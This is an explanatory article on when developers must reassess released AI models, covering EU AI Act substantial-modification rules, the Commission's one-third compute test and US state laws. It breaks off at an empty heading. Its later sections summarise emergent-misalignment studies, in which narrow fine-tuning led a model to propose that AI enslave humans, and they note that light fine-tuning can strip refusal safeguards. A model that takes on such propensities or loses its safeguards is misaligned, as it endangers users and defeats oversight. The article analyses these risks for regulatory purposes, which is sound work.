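# What counts as new information or a substantial modification in the duty to reassess a released AI model

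## What a duty to reassess a released AI model is

A duty to reassess a released AI model requires the model's developer to repeat all or part of the risk assessment on which it based the release. Before a company releases a powerful language model, it normally tests for dangers such as whether the model could help someone build a biological weapon or break into computer networks. It then decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable, and adds safeguards if it is not. Several laws, codes of practice, company policies and contracts in Europe and the United States now require developers to return to that assessment later. Some of this work follows a regular schedule, but much of the more demanding work is required only after an event, such as a change to the model or a discovery about it. The rule that specifies which events count is called the trigger.

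### Why an assessment goes stale

A model of this kind is a very large set of numbers, called parameters or weights, that training adjusts until the model produces useful output. The assessment at release covers one version of those numbers, as used in the product the developer planned, and relies on the test methods available at the time.

Developers keep training their models after release to fix faults or add skills, and other companies do the same with models they did not build. Fine-tuning means training an existing model further on a smaller, chosen set of data. A law firm might fine-tune a general model on contracts, and someone else might fine-tune it to stop refusing dangerous requests. Outsiders can fine-tune a model on their own machines if the developer has published the weights, and sometimes through the developer's online service if it has not.

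The risk can also grow even if the weights don't change. The developer may connect the model to a web browser, a command line or a customer's email. Testers may find an ability that the first tests missed. Or the model may cause harm that nobody expected.

The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice of July 2025 ("the Code") distinguishes between a model's capabilities, propensities and affordances. Companies that sign it must examine all three, according to *Indicator Risk Identification* (2025), part of a comparison of the main developers by the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit. Capabilities are what the model can do. Propensities are what it tends to do, and the usual example is hallucinating, or presenting invented facts as true (AI Frontiers, *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety*). Affordances are what its surroundings allow it to do, which depends on factors such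 as its access to tools (AI Frontiers) and the degree of human oversight (CSET, a technology policy centre at Georgetown University, 2025). A model that can write attack code poses a larger risk on a machine where it can run that code unsupervised than it does in a chat window. Fine-tuning can change capabilities and propensities, and a new tool changes affordances, while better testing changes only what people know about the model.

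### Change triggers and information triggers

A change trigger requires reassessment when the model, its tools or its use has changed, while an information trigger requires it when something new is learned about the model, even if the model has not changed.

Suppose a developer tests a model on 100 network break-in exercises, allowing one attempt at each, and it solves 20. Company policy requires stronger safeguards once a model can solve half, so the company releases it in March without them. In June a university group runs the same exercises on the same model but allows five attempts at each. If every attempt has an independent 20% chance of success, the model now solves about 67 of the 100, because the chance of at least one success in five is 1 − 0.8⁵, or 0.67. (Real attempts at the same task tend to fail together, so the true gain would be smaller.) The March result no longer supports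 the release, since a real intruder can also try five times. But nobody has retrained the model or given it a tool, so a rule that requires reassessment only when the model changes would leave the March assessment in place.

The university group used elicitation, which is technical work to bring out a model's full abilities and tendencies during testing. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025), the Code requires signatories to use at least state-of-the-art elicitation, matched to the people who might misuse the model and to its expected use. The methods include more computing time per question, better prompts, fine-tuning, tools, and scaffolding, which is software around the model that breaks a task into steps and feeds the results back in. The institute found five-attempt scores already in use in reported tests for chemical,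 biological, radiological and nuclear risks. Because elicitation keeps improving, a test result is better read as a lower bound on what the model can do than as a measurement of it.

A well-drafted change trigger can apply even when the model's weights stay the same, for example when the developer connects the model to a command line and so changes its tools. One event can also be both a modification and new information. If someone outside the company fine-tunes a published model and uncovers a dangerous skill, they have modified a model and also revealed something about the developer's original.

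The Code combines both kinds, according to its text in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*. Signatories run light, often automated evaluations at trigger points that they choose and justify. They may define these points by time, training compute, development stage, user access, affordances or inference compute (the computing power a model uses while it answers). Most of these measure change. For new information, signatories monitor the model after release and take account of serious incidents. If the results give cause for concern, they broaden or deepen the assessment, or repeat the full process of identifying the risks, analysing each one, deciding whether the risks are acceptable and, if not, adding safeguards and starting again. Signatories must complete the full process at least before release and again when the Code's conditions for updating a Model Report apply.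 The Model Report is the document in which a signatory justifies to the EU's AI Office its judgement that the risks are acceptable. Signatories need not redo earlier work that still holds.

### Training compute as a measure of change

Some rules need a numerical measure, usually training compute, which is the number of arithmetic operations used to train or modify a model, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP). The European Commission explains in its *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) that this measure is useful because it is roughly proportional to the number of parameters multiplied by the number of training examples, so it combines model size and data into one figure that developers can estimate.

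A common rule of thumb is that training a model takes six floating-point operations (FLOP) per parameter per token, where a token is a word or piece of a word. By that rule, training a model with a billion parameters on about 17 trillion tokens of text takes 10^23 FLOP. Above this level, the Commission generally treats a model that can produce language, or make images or video from text, as a general-purpose AI model, which can do a wide range of tasks and serve as a component of many products. Training a model with a hundred times as many parameters on the same text takes 10^25 FLOP. Above that level, the EU's AI Act presumes that a model belongs to its most demanding class, general-purpose models with systemic risk.

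Training compute is a poor measure of some changes that matter for reassessment. Connecting a model to a tool adds nothing to the count because it involves no training. Under the guidelines, developers also exclude the compute they spend on evaluations and on red-teaming, in which testers deliberately attack a model, so a dangerous discovery during these tests doesn't change the count. The European Commission calls training compute "an imperfect proxy for generality and capabilities".

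### The instruments and their legal force

The AI Act, which is binding across the EU, entered into force on 1 August 2024. Its duties fall mainly on the provider, the company or person that develops a model or system, or has it developed, and places it on the EU market under its own name. The Act has one set of rules for models and another for AI systems, the finished products that contain them. The rules for general-purpose models have applied since 2 August 2025, and providers of models already on the market by then have until 2 August 2027 to comply. Under a 2026 amendment, the rules for high-risk systems apply from 2 December 2027 for some systems and from 2 August 2028 for AI inside regulated products, according to the European Parliament's timeline *AI Act* (2025), which its research service updated in October 2026.

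According to the Act's preamble, providers of models with systemic risk should assess and mitigate risks continuously over the model's whole life. The preamble doesn't define what "continuously" means in day-to-day practice, but two non-binding instruments give more detail.

The Commission's guidelines of 18 July 2025 bind neither providers nor courts, and only the Court of Justice of the European Union can interpret the AI Act authoritatively. But the Commission bases its enforcement on the guidelines, so providers have a strong reason to follow them. The guidelines include the one-third test for downstream modifiers, which are companies that alter someone else's model.

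The other is the Code, which is voluntary and was published the same month. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* names Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Mistral AI and OpenAI among the signatories. CSET reported that Meta had said by July 2025 that it would not sign. Companies that don't sign must still comply with the Act and show how they do so. The European Commission warns that they may receive more requests for information, including about modifications to their models.

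Signatories to the Code can demonstrate compliance more easily, and enforcement focuses on whether they keep to the Code. The Commission may also count their commitments in their favour when it sets a fine. CSET overstates the Code's effect when it writes that signatories get a "presumption of conformity", meaning that regulators assume they comply with the law. Under the guidelines, only harmonised standards, which are technical norms that European standards bodies write at the Commission's request, carry that presumption, and the European Parliament confirms this. As of October 2026, the Commission had not yet requested any such standards for general-purpose models.

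In the United States, the binding rules are state laws. California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, has been in force since January 2026. New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027. US laws of this kind rely on terms such as "material" and "substantially modified", mostly without numerical thresholds.

Company frameworks are the developers' own policies for handling severe risks. In November 2025 the Future of Life Institute listed Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, all updated that year. A company can rewrite its framework on its own authority, but these policies are now tied to the law. The Code commits signatories to adopt a framework, keep it current, and log every change and the reason for it. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), a sample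 framework from an organisation that evaluates AI systems, draws primarily on the Code and secondarily on SB 53 and existing company policies.

A hospital or bank that builds on a model can require by contract that it get notice, or that fresh tests be run, when its supplier alters the model. Such a clause can be stricter than any statute, but it binds and protects only the parties to the contract.

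### Enforcement in the EU since August 2026

The EU's rules for general-purpose AI models applied for a year without penalties. On 2 August 2026, the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, gained the power to enforce them (European Commission, *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*, 2026). The office can demand information and access to a model for its own evaluations. It can also require safeguards, restrict or recall a model, and impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* describes "technical compliance dialogues" with providers as the office's first tool of choice.

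The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026. Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents providers, writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that providers of systemic-risk models received additional questions on Article 55, the part of the Act that requires them to evaluate models, reduce risks and report serious incidents. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's vice-president for technology, described some of the requests' content in Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*. The Commission asked how developers prevent the theft of their models, how much access they give outside evaluators, how they handle outside safety recommendations, and how they monitor use after release. The last three are ways new information about a released model reaches its developer.

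Euractiv reported that more than 30 companies received questions about copyright, but The Star's *EU questions dozens of companies using new AI powers* (2026), an AFP story, gives that figure for the requests as a whole. The requests came after OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed in July that their models had broken into outside systems during security tests. The requests are a preliminary step, not a formal investigation.

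### What hangs on the definitions

A full reassessment is expensive. It can involve benchmarks, red-teaming and what CSET calls human uplift studies, which measure how much better people perform a task with the model's help. Developers adjust their products often. If every adjustment required a full reassessment, specialists would spend their time confirming old results, and a developer might delay a safety fix to avoid triggering another one.

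A threshold can also become too low over time. The experts who chaired the drafting of the Code's safety chapter assumed that the chapter would apply to only about 5 to 15 providers. In a statement published with the Future of Life Institute copy of the text, they warned that the 10^25 FLOP threshold might soon cover hundreds of models, many far from the most advanced.

If the threshold is too high, the rule has no practical effect. The European Commission acknowledges that few modifications currently meet its one-third test and describes the test as primarily forward-looking.

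Vague wording can have the same effect, because the developer is the first to decide whether the trigger has been met and must do the extra work if it has. Even a precise trigger may rest on a standard that the developer chose. CSET points out that providers under the Code decide for themselves what level of risk they accept, although they must set it in advance. In the break-in example, the developer that set its threshold at half the exercises would have to act on the June result of 67, while a competitor with an identical model and a threshold of 80 could leave its assessment unchanged.

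## How EU law defines a substantial modification of a high-risk AI system

The AI Act defines "substantial modification" for AI systems, not for the general-purpose models inside them. In practice the term applies to high-risk systems, because only they undergo the formal assessment that the definition uses as its baseline. A company that modifies a general-purpose model faces the Commission's one-third test instead. The rules for systems still matter when a model changes, because a new model can alter a product that looks the same to its users.

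### The assessment that serves as the baseline

A system counts as high-risk if it is a regulated product, such as a medical device, or a safety component of one, and the product needs a third-party check. It also counts as high-risk if its intended purpose appears in Annex III, which lists uses in eight areas, including education, employment and law enforcement. Software that ranks job applicants, for example, falls under employment.

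The provider of a high-risk system must carry out a conformity assessment to show whether the system meets the requirements in Chapter III, Section 2 of the Act. These include requirements for risk management, data governance, technical documentation, human oversight, accuracy and robustness. For most Annex III uses, including hiring, the provider does the assessment without an outside body, under Article 43(2) as reproduced in the law firm Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). Some biometric systems need a notified body, which is an officially designated outside assessor. Regulated products follow the procedure in their own sector's law.

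The vendor of a hiring tool therefore writes the document against which everyone will later measure its changes.

### The wording of Article 3(23)

Under Article 3(23), a substantial modification is a change to an AI system after its release that the provider did not foresee or plan in the initial conformity assessment. The change must also affect the system's compliance with the Section 2 requirements or alter the intended purpose for which the system was assessed.

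The definition requires a change to the system after release, so new information alone does not count as a substantial modification. If researchers show that a hiring tool marks down older applicants, but the vendor has not altered it, there is no substantial modification. Other parts of the Act deal with such discoveries. Providers must monitor their systems in use and look for any need for corrective action. If a notified body finds that a system no longer meets the requirements, it must suspend, withdraw or restrict the system's certificate unless the provider fixes the problem in time. Certificates also expire after at most four years for Annex III systems and five for regulated products, and extending them requires a reassessment. These certificate rules do not apply to a vendor that assessed its own hiring tool, because it has no certificate.

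**Not foreseen or planned.** Article 3(23) does not specify how precisely the first assessment must describe a future change. Providers can therefore choose strategically how broadly to describe it, as Schnurr (2026) points out in *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act*, a paper for the think tank Centre on Regulation in Europe (CERRE).

Article 43(4) is more exact about systems that continue to learn after release, such as a tool that adjusts its rankings to recruiters' feedback. Changes to these systems are exempt if the provider determined them in advance, at the time of the initial assessment, and recorded them in the technical documentation. Schnurr adds that they must stay within the limits set in the risk assessment. (Medical device regulators use approved change plans for a similar purpose.)

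**Compliance or purpose.** The Act refers to compliance being "affected", which is broader than "breached". On Schnurr's reading, an update can therefore count as a substantial modification even if the system still meets every requirement, but to a different degree. Taken literally, the word would even include improvements. Schnurr proposes that official guidance limit it to significant effects on performance, bias or robustness, and to new functions that create or increase risks.

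Schnurr's list of relevant changes includes some that involve no training, such as new tools, revised system prompts (the standing instructions a model receives before each task), reconfigured filters and changes to human oversight.

Article 3(12) defines a system's intended purpose as the use the provider intends, including its context and conditions, as set out in the instructions, technical documentation and sales material. A provider could therefore alter the purpose by advertising a new use, but Article 3(23) also requires a change to the system, and it is unclear whether a new brochure alone would count. Schnurr thinks a move from one use listed in Annex III to another can be assumed to be substantial. It is harder to judge when a system's use expands within a single listed use, for example when a retailer that screened applicants for shop-floor jobs starts to screen applicants for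 every job it advertises.

### A hiring tool with a new language model

One of Schnurr's cases concerns a tool that screens applications for entry-level retail jobs. Its vendor replaces the underlying general-purpose model with a newer version, which significantly changes the tool's accuracy. Schnurr leaves open whether this is a substantial modification because the answer depends on the first assessment.

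Suppose the vendor originally recorded that the tool agreed with experienced recruiters on 84% of applications, and that its shortlisting rates for equally qualified men and women differed by 3 percentage points. With the successor model, agreement rises to 90% but the gap widens to 6 points.

The model swap is a change after release, even if the retailer sees the same screen as before. The tool's purpose stays the same as long as it still ranks outside applicants for the same jobs. The purpose would probably change if the vendor used the new model to judge video interviews and also sold the tool for promotion decisions. Schnurr considers a substantial modification likely in a version of the case where the retailer makes roughly those additions itself.

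On any natural reading, the change affects compliance. Both figures have changed, and the wider gap is relevant to the Act's requirements about bias. The vendor's evidence also comes from tests of a model that the product no longer contains, so it could not show that a 6-point gap is acceptable, even if it is.

Whether the vendor must reassess the tool now depends on what it foresaw. If the vendor named one model in its assessment and didn't mention a replacement, the swap is unforeseen and the vendor must assess the tool again. Suppose instead that the vendor provided for successors from the same developer that pass the same tests with at least 82% agreement and a gap of no more than 4 points. The swap still falls outside the plan because this successor's gap is too large. If the gap had been 3 points, the vendor could have installed the successor without a new conformity assessment.

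If the original plan had set a limit of 8 points, the successor's 6-point gap would also have fallen within it. The vendor would have needed to show at the outset that the tool met the Act's requirements even with an 8-point gap, which somewhat limits how generous a plan can be. But no outside body checks that reasoning before the tool goes on sale.

The hardest case is an assessment whose only statement about future changes is that the vendor will update the model from time to time. Article 3(23) does not specify whether that is enough for a later update to count as planned. The exemption for learning systems suggests that a provider should be more specific, but it fits this case poorly because the tool is not learning; the vendor is replacing one finished model with another. A regulator seems unlikely to accept such a vague statement, because the definition would then cover very few changes.

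The date of the change can also be uncertain. Vendors often try a new version on a small share of users first. According to Schnurr, such a trial could count either as research on the new version or as deployment of a modified system. The Act exempts research and testing before release, but not testing in real-world conditions, which is regulated under a separate procedure for high-risk systems.

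Gradual change is another difficulty. Five updates that each widen the gap by one point would take it from 3 to 8, and the vendor might treat each one as minor. Schnurr suggests that the AI Office consider a periodic check on whether small updates have added up to a substantial modification, weighed against the extra work for companies. Otherwise, Schnurr wants routine updates kept outside the regime. Apple, Booking.com and Microsoft, which would benefit from that approach, gave support or input to the CERRE series in which the paper appeared, though CERRE states that they are not responsible for the content.

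The definition also applies to one system at a time. In Schnurr's hospital example, one AI system scores patients' risk before surgery, and two others use the score to advise on anaesthetic doses and to set alarm thresholds on the ward. The first vendor recalibrates its system under a plan it declared in advance, which improves accuracy for elderly patients. This recalibration is probably not a substantial modification. But the other two systems now receive scores on a different scale from the one their vendors tested, so the ward alarms may get worse even though nobody has changed them.

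### A new assessment, and sometimes a new provider

After a substantial modification, Article 43(4) requires a new conformity assessment, whether the provider intends to sell the modified system to others or the current customer keeps using it. The provider may not have to repeat everything, because the Commission's Blue Guide, a 2022 handbook on EU product rules, allows companies to reuse tests and documents on aspects that the modification does not affect. In the hiring case, the vendor might keep its documents on human oversight but would have to redo its accuracy and bias tests.

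If the vendor made the swap, it remains the provider and does this work. Under Article 25(1), any distributor, importer, deployer (an organisation that uses the system) or other third party becomes the provider if it makes a substantial modification and the system remains high-risk. A retailer that replaced the model in its own copy of the tool would take on the provider's duties, including the new assessment, and the vendor would stop being the provider of that particular system.

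The retailer would struggle to assess a product it did not build, so Article 25(2) requires the original provider to help. The provider must supply the necessary documentation, disclose known limitations and failure modes, and give targeted technical access for testing. It is exempt if it has clearly specified that its system is not to be changed into a high-risk one. This exemption fits a general product better than a hiring tool that was already high-risk.

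The same transfer happens when someone gives a system that was not high-risk a high-risk purpose. A company that builds a CV filter on a general chatbot becomes the provider of a high-risk system even if it doesn't change the chatbot's technology. Such cases have no earlier conformity assessment to compare with, and Schnurr finds the boundary unclear. For instance, personnel staff might use an ordinary AI office assistant to summarise CVs, or an AI agent might compare candidates as one step in a wider task that nobody thought of as recruitment.

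Schnurr finds no direct duty on a third party to tell the original provider that it has modified a system, so the provider may not learn of the change. Article 25(4) requires suppliers of models to agree in writing with the provider of a high-risk system on the information and technical access the provider needs to comply. But if a developer replaces the model behind its online service, and so changes every hiring tool built on it, Article 25 does not specify whether the developer or the tool's vendor has made the modification.

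### The 2026 amendments and older systems

*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed most of these duties. It entered into force on 27 July 2026. The duties for Annex III uses, such as hiring, were originally due to begin on 2 August 2026 and now begin on 2 December 2027. Those for AI in regulated products begin on 2 August 2028. The definition in Article 3(23) has formally applied since February 2025, but it has little practical effect until these duties begin.

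The regulation did not change Article 3(23), Article 25(1) or Article 43(4). It rewrote Article 25(2), adding the list of what an original provider must hand over, and made breaches of the cooperation duties in Article 25(2) and (4) punishable by fines. It also removed machinery from the products to which the Act's high-risk rules apply directly. For AI in machines, the relevant definition of substantial modification will be the similar one in the EU's Machinery Regulation, which, according to Schnurr, applies from January 2027.

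A rewritten Article 111(2) covers systems already on the market when the high-risk rules start to apply. The Act applies to them only if, from that date, they undergo "significant changes in their designs". Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. According to the preamble, the grace period applies to a type and model, so a vendor that lawfully sold one unit before the date can keep selling others of the same type and model without new obligations.

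This trigger has to be worded differently from Article 3(23) because an older hiring tool never had a conformity assessment under the Act, so there is no record of what its vendor foresaw. A planned change therefore counts as much as an unplanned one. The article containing the trigger mentions design but not purpose, and it does not define "significant". The preamble doesn't clarify the term, since it first makes the grace period last only while the design "remains unchanged" and then has it end with a significant change.

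If the vendor in the example first sells the tool in November 2027 and replaces the language model in March 2028, it must decide whether the replacement is a significant change in design. If it is, the whole high-risk regime applies immediately, including a first conformity assessment. The argument that the change is significant looks strong if the model does most of the ranking, and weaker if it only extracts dates and job titles for a separate scoring formula. The vendor can't always avoid the question by keeping the old model, because the model's developer may withdraw it.

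### The Blue Guide and the Cyber Resilience Act

The AI Act took the idea of substantial modification from older EU product law. Schnurr sets out the Blue Guide's three conditions, all of which must hold: the product's original performance, purpose or type has been modified in a way not foreseen in the initial risk assessment; the nature of the hazard has changed or the level of risk has increased; and the product is made available or put into service. Under the guide, software updates count as maintenance if they do not affect compliance.

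The AI Act is stricter than the Blue Guide in two respects. An unforeseen change of purpose is enough under Article 3(23), while the Blue Guide also requires a new hazard or a higher risk. The Act also has no equivalent of the Blue Guide's third condition, since Article 43(4) applies even when the modified system stays with its current user. The two might also differ on compliance. A successor model that improved the hiring tool on every measure would bring no new hazard or higher risk, so it would not count as a substantial modification under the Blue Guide, but it could still "affect" compliance in the AI Act's sense.

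The Cyber Resilience Act, which sets security rules for products with digital elements, is closer in wording to the AI Act. Its Article 3(30) has the same two alternatives, an effect on compliance or a modified purpose, but no clause about changes foreseen in the first assessment. The Commission's draft guidance, as summarised by Schnurr, brings that idea back by distinguishing substantial from routine software updates according to whether they introduce new or increased risks not anticipated in the original risk assessment. The factors include new attack routes or scenarios and changes in the likelihood or impact of known risks. If the Commission read the AI Act in the same way, an update that only improved a system would normally not count as a substantial modification.

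The final guidance followed on 27 July 2026, according to the European Commission's *Commission publishes new guidance to support timely Cyber Resilience Act implementation*. It is not binding, covers substantial modification among other topics, and contains 67 practical examples in all. The main duties under the Cyber Resilience Act begin on 11 December 2027, nine days after those for hiring tools under the AI Act, so some vendors will have to apply both definitions to the same update almost from the start. Schnurr considers the guidance useful to the AI Act mainly for its method, because it deals only with cybersecurity. For example, a list of attack routes would not help anyone decide whether a wider gap between men and women is substantial.

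The AI Act requires the Commission to produce guidelines on substantial modification (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *Article 96*). They were still in preparation when Schnurr wrote in June 2026. In May, the European Commission issued for consultation its *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), which address the prior question of which systems are high-risk. In the preamble to the July regulation, the European Union's legislators urged the Commission to have supporting measures ready in time for the new dates, but they set no deadline for the guidelines on substantial modification.

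## The one-third compute test for companies that modify another company's model

The AI Act's rules for general-purpose models bind providers, so a company that fine-tunes someone else's model has duties under them only if the change makes it a provider. According to the Act's preamble, models "may be modified or fine-tuned into new models", but the Act does not specify when that happens. The European Commission addressed this in paragraphs 60 to 71 of its July 2025 guidelines. If the original model has systemic risk, these paragraphs determine whether the modifier must assess the risks itself. For other models, they determine only whether the modifier must document the change and meet some copyright duties.

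### A significant change, and one third as its indicator

Under paragraph 62, a downstream modifier counts as the new version's provider only when its changes significantly alter how general or capable the model is, or how much systemic risk it poses. Applying that test requires knowing how the modified model behaves. Paragraph 63 therefore adds an "indicative criterion" that a company can check in advance, which is whether the modification uses more than a third of the original model's training compute.

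"Indicative" means that the one-third figure is evidence of a significant change but does not define one, so a modification could be significant below that figure or insignificant above it. On its question-and-answer page, however, the European Commission writes that modifiers become providers "only in exceptional circumstances" and presents the one-third figure as the condition itself. A company that read only that page would not know to consider the qualitative test.

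The Commission expects a modification of this size to change the model noticeably and to use a lot of new data, which matters for copyright. For models with systemic risk, it adds that the original provider could not reasonably have foreseen the change in risk when it assessed the model. The Commission cites no experiments to support setting the threshold at a third instead of a tenth or a half.

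The threshold is relative because a fixed limit would catch people who modify large models first. Modifying a model usually means training it on additional data, and the compute needed for each token grows with the number of parameters, so training a model ten times as large on the same text takes about ten times the compute. With a ratio, the number of parameters cancels out. For an ordinary language model, the test is then whether the modifier trained it on more than a third as many tokens as the original developer did.

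The ratio still treats some models differently, because the longer the original developer trained a model, the more a modifier can train it further without becoming a provider. The guidelines' annex lists one model with 3.8 billion parameters trained on 3.3 trillion tokens, and another with 1.7 billion parameters trained on 36 trillion. Training on 2 trillion more tokens would put the first model well over its threshold of 1.1 trillion, but would reach only a sixth of the second's threshold of 12 trillion.

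### A worked example

Suppose a developer trained a model with 70 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens. At six operations per parameter per token, the training compute was:

6 × (7 × 10^10) × (1.5 × 10^13) = 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP

This figure is below 10^25 FLOP, so the Act does not presume systemic risk. A third of it is 2.1 × 10^24 FLOP, which a modifier would reach after training the model on 5 trillion tokens.

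A law firm that fine-tunes the model on 1 billion tokens of contracts, a large collection, uses 4.2 × 10^20 FLOP, or one five-thousandth of the threshold. The annex gives a second way to estimate compute, from the number of chips, how long they run, their peak speed and how much of that speed the software uses. With the annex's figures for Nvidia's H100 chip, the law firm's job takes about 240 chip-hours, or a little over a day on eight chips. Reaching the threshold would take about 1.2 million chip-hours, or seven weeks on a thousand chips.

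### Which compute counts

The annex defines training compute in two ways. For a model without systemic risk, it includes only the compute that directly contributes to updating the model's parameters. For a model with systemic risk, or to determine whether a model belongs in that class, it is cumulative and in principle includes all compute that contributed to the model's capabilities.

The cumulative count includes the compute used to generate private synthetic data, which is training material written by another model. If a company generates 100 samples and trains on the best 10, it counts the compute for all 100. It can leave out testing, publicly available synthetic data, failed experiments, and the training of auxiliary models such as reward models, which score a model's answers during training.

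The difference between the two counts matters for reinforcement learning, where a model attempts a task many times and training favours the attempts that scored well. Generating the attempts can take much of the compute. A modifier would probably include that compute under the cumulative count, because the attempts resemble private synthetic data, but could argue under the narrower count that only the update steps qualify. The Commission does not specifically address reinforcement learning, although many companies now use it to specialise general models.

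Estimates may also be off by 30% in either direction. If a modifier estimates its compute at 30% of the original model's, and both figures are off by up to that much, the true ratio could be anywhere from about 16% to 56%. This margin could change the result in a close case, but it rarely matters for light fine-tuning, which is thousands of times below the one-third threshold.

### When the original figure is unknown

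Developers often keep their training compute secret. If a modifier cannot be expected to know the figure and cannot estimate it, paragraph 64 substitutes a fixed threshold, which is a third of 10^25 FLOP for a model with systemic risk and a third of 10^23 FLOP (about 3.3 × 10^22) for any other general-purpose model.

In the example, the threshold would fall from 2.1 × 10^24 to 3.3 × 10^22 FLOP, and the modifier would reach it after about 79 billion tokens instead of 5 trillion. Two companies could therefore fine-tune the same model on the same 100 billion tokens with different legal results. A company that knew the original model's training compute would be at 2% of its threshold, while one that did not know it would exceed its threshold.

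When a modifier doesn't know how much compute was used to train the original model, the Commission assumes the smallest amount that would normally qualify a model as general-purpose. General-purpose models typically took at least 10^23 FLOP to train, so a third of that is roughly the lowest threshold any such model could have. A modifier can use a higher threshold only by showing that the original model was larger. The assumption is cautious, and it also removes a reason for modifiers to avoid finding out how much compute the original used.

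But the fallback can impose duties on a modifier because the original developer kept its training compute secret. The fallback threshold also jumps at 10^25 FLOP. A modifier who doesn't know the original figure faces a threshold a hundred times lower for a model just below that level than for one just above it. The fallback applies only if the modifier "cannot estimate" the figure, which limits both problems. Anyone who downloads a model's weights can count its parameters and, if the developer has published the number of training tokens, use the formula to estimate the compute.

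### Duties after crossing the line

If the original model has no systemic risk and the modification does not create any, a company that exceeds the one-third compute threshold mostly has to do paperwork. It must document its changes for the AI Office and for companies that build on the model, adopt a copyright policy for the data it added, and publish a summary of that data. If it is based outside the EU, it must appoint a representative there. It has no duty to test the modified model for dangerous capabilities.

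If the original model has systemic risk, the Commission presumes that the modified one does too. The modifier must notify the Commission within two weeks of meeting the threshold or learning that it will, and must give its compute estimate to two significant figures. It also takes on the duties in Article 55, which include protecting the model against theft. It can argue that its version is an exception and poses no systemic risk, for example because the modification removed capabilities, but it cannot base this argument on safeguards it has added.

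It is unclear how much of the original provider's assessment the modifier may reuse. The Act's preamble limits a modifier's duties to the modification, but risks come from the whole model. The European Commission's *Targeted consultation in preparation of the Commission Guidelines* (2025), a draft from April, stated that the modifier should assess systemic risk anew for the modified model, taking account of any available information about the original. The final guidelines omit that sentence. A modifier following the Code could still rely on earlier work that remains valid, if the original provider shares it.

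### Small modifications with large effects

The amount of compute used to modify a model can be a poor measure of how much the model changed. The best-known evidence is emergent misalignment, in which training a model on one narrow kind of bad behaviour makes it behave badly in general.

Betley and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Misalignment*, fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which the assistant answered a coding request with insecure code and didn't mention the flaw. They then asked the model open questions unrelated to code. On eight questions they had selected, it gave misaligned answers about 20% of the time, such as proposing that AI should enslave humans or giving dangerous advice. The rate was about 6% on a broader set of questions fixed in advance. The original GPT-4o gave no misaligned answers to the eight questions. The effect almost disappeared when the researchers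 changed the examples so that the user asked for insecure code for a security class. The apparent intent behind the flawed code therefore seems to matter, since the code alone doesn't explain the result.

If each example were 500 tokens, the set would contain 3 million tokens. Training the 70-billion-parameter model in the worked example on them once would take about 1.3 × 10^18 FLOP, less than a millionth of its threshold.

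Later experiments reproduced the effect with other data and other models. *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment* (Turner, Soligo and colleagues, 2025) reports it in models trained on bad medical advice, risky financial advice and reckless advice about extreme sports. Some of these models gave misaligned answers up to 40% of the time, and the effect appeared in models with as few as 0.5 billion parameters. Researchers at OpenAI also found the effect in 2025 and reversed it by training an affected model on a few hundred harmless examples, so a tiny modification can apparently repair a model as well as damage it.

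Most of the fine-tuned GPT-4o's answers remained normal, and the training did not give it new abilities, so these results don't show that every small modification is dangerous. But they expose a weakness in the compute figure and in the qualitative test in paragraph 62, which covers changes in generality, capabilities and systemic risk. Emergent misalignment is a change in propensity, so it could count only as a change in systemic risk, which the Act ties to the capabilities of the most advanced models. For an ordinary general-purpose model, even a severe change in behaviour might not meet the test.

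Light fine-tuning can also weaken a model's safeguards, including its training to refuse harmful requests. If the model has dangerous knowledge, this could increase systemic risk without adding any capability. The European Commission assumed in its April 2025 draft "that no downstream modification significantly changes systemic risk" as of that date. That assumption was already hard to defend, and the final guidelines do not repeat it.

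### The case for compute, and the alternatives

The Commission has a reasonable answer to part of this criticism. It describes the criterion as primarily forward-looking, and the qualitative test remains in place for smaller changes. A company can calculate compute before it starts training, but it can measure behaviour only afterwards and at some cost. A Commission spokesperson also said in The Stack's *Not sure if you've developed a general purpose AI model or not* that the many European businesses that adapt existing models "should not be unduly burdened" if they make only a small modification.

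The Commission's reasoning about foreseeability is a further defence of the one-third test. If a large modification shifts responsibility because the original provider could not have foreseen its effects, then the original provider should foresee the effects of common, light fine-tuning. A developer that publishes the weights of a model with systemic risk would therefore test fine-tuned versions before release, including versions with weakened safeguards. This arrangement is sensible for such models, but it does not help with other models, whose providers have no duty to assess systemic risk.

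*A Framework to Categorise Modified General-Purpose AI Models as New Models* (Pacchiardi, Burden and colleagues, 2025), a study for the Commission's research centre, considers two ways to measure how much a modification changes a model. The more direct one compares the behaviour of the original and modified models, through either profiles of their capabilities or their answers to individual questions. The other uses proxies such as compute and the amount of data. The European Commission (2025) says that the research series that includes this study informed its guidelines. Comparing individual answers could reveal changes that an average score hides, but only if the test includes the right questions. A coding benchmark, for example, would not have revealed what Betley and colleagues found.

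*The regulation of fine-tuning* (Hacker and Holweg, 2025) proposes a hybrid legal test to separate substantial from insubstantial modifications. According to *Defining AI Models and AI Systems* (2026), the test treats system prompts and minor fine-tuning as insubstantial, and jailbreaking (getting around a model's safeguards) and reinforcement learning from human or AI feedback as substantial. The test would catch some changes that fall below the one-third compute threshold. But it still has to separate minor from substantial fine-tuning, and the 6,000 examples in the GPT-4o experiment would look minor to most people who saw only the dataset's size.

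### Who would apply the qualitative test below one third

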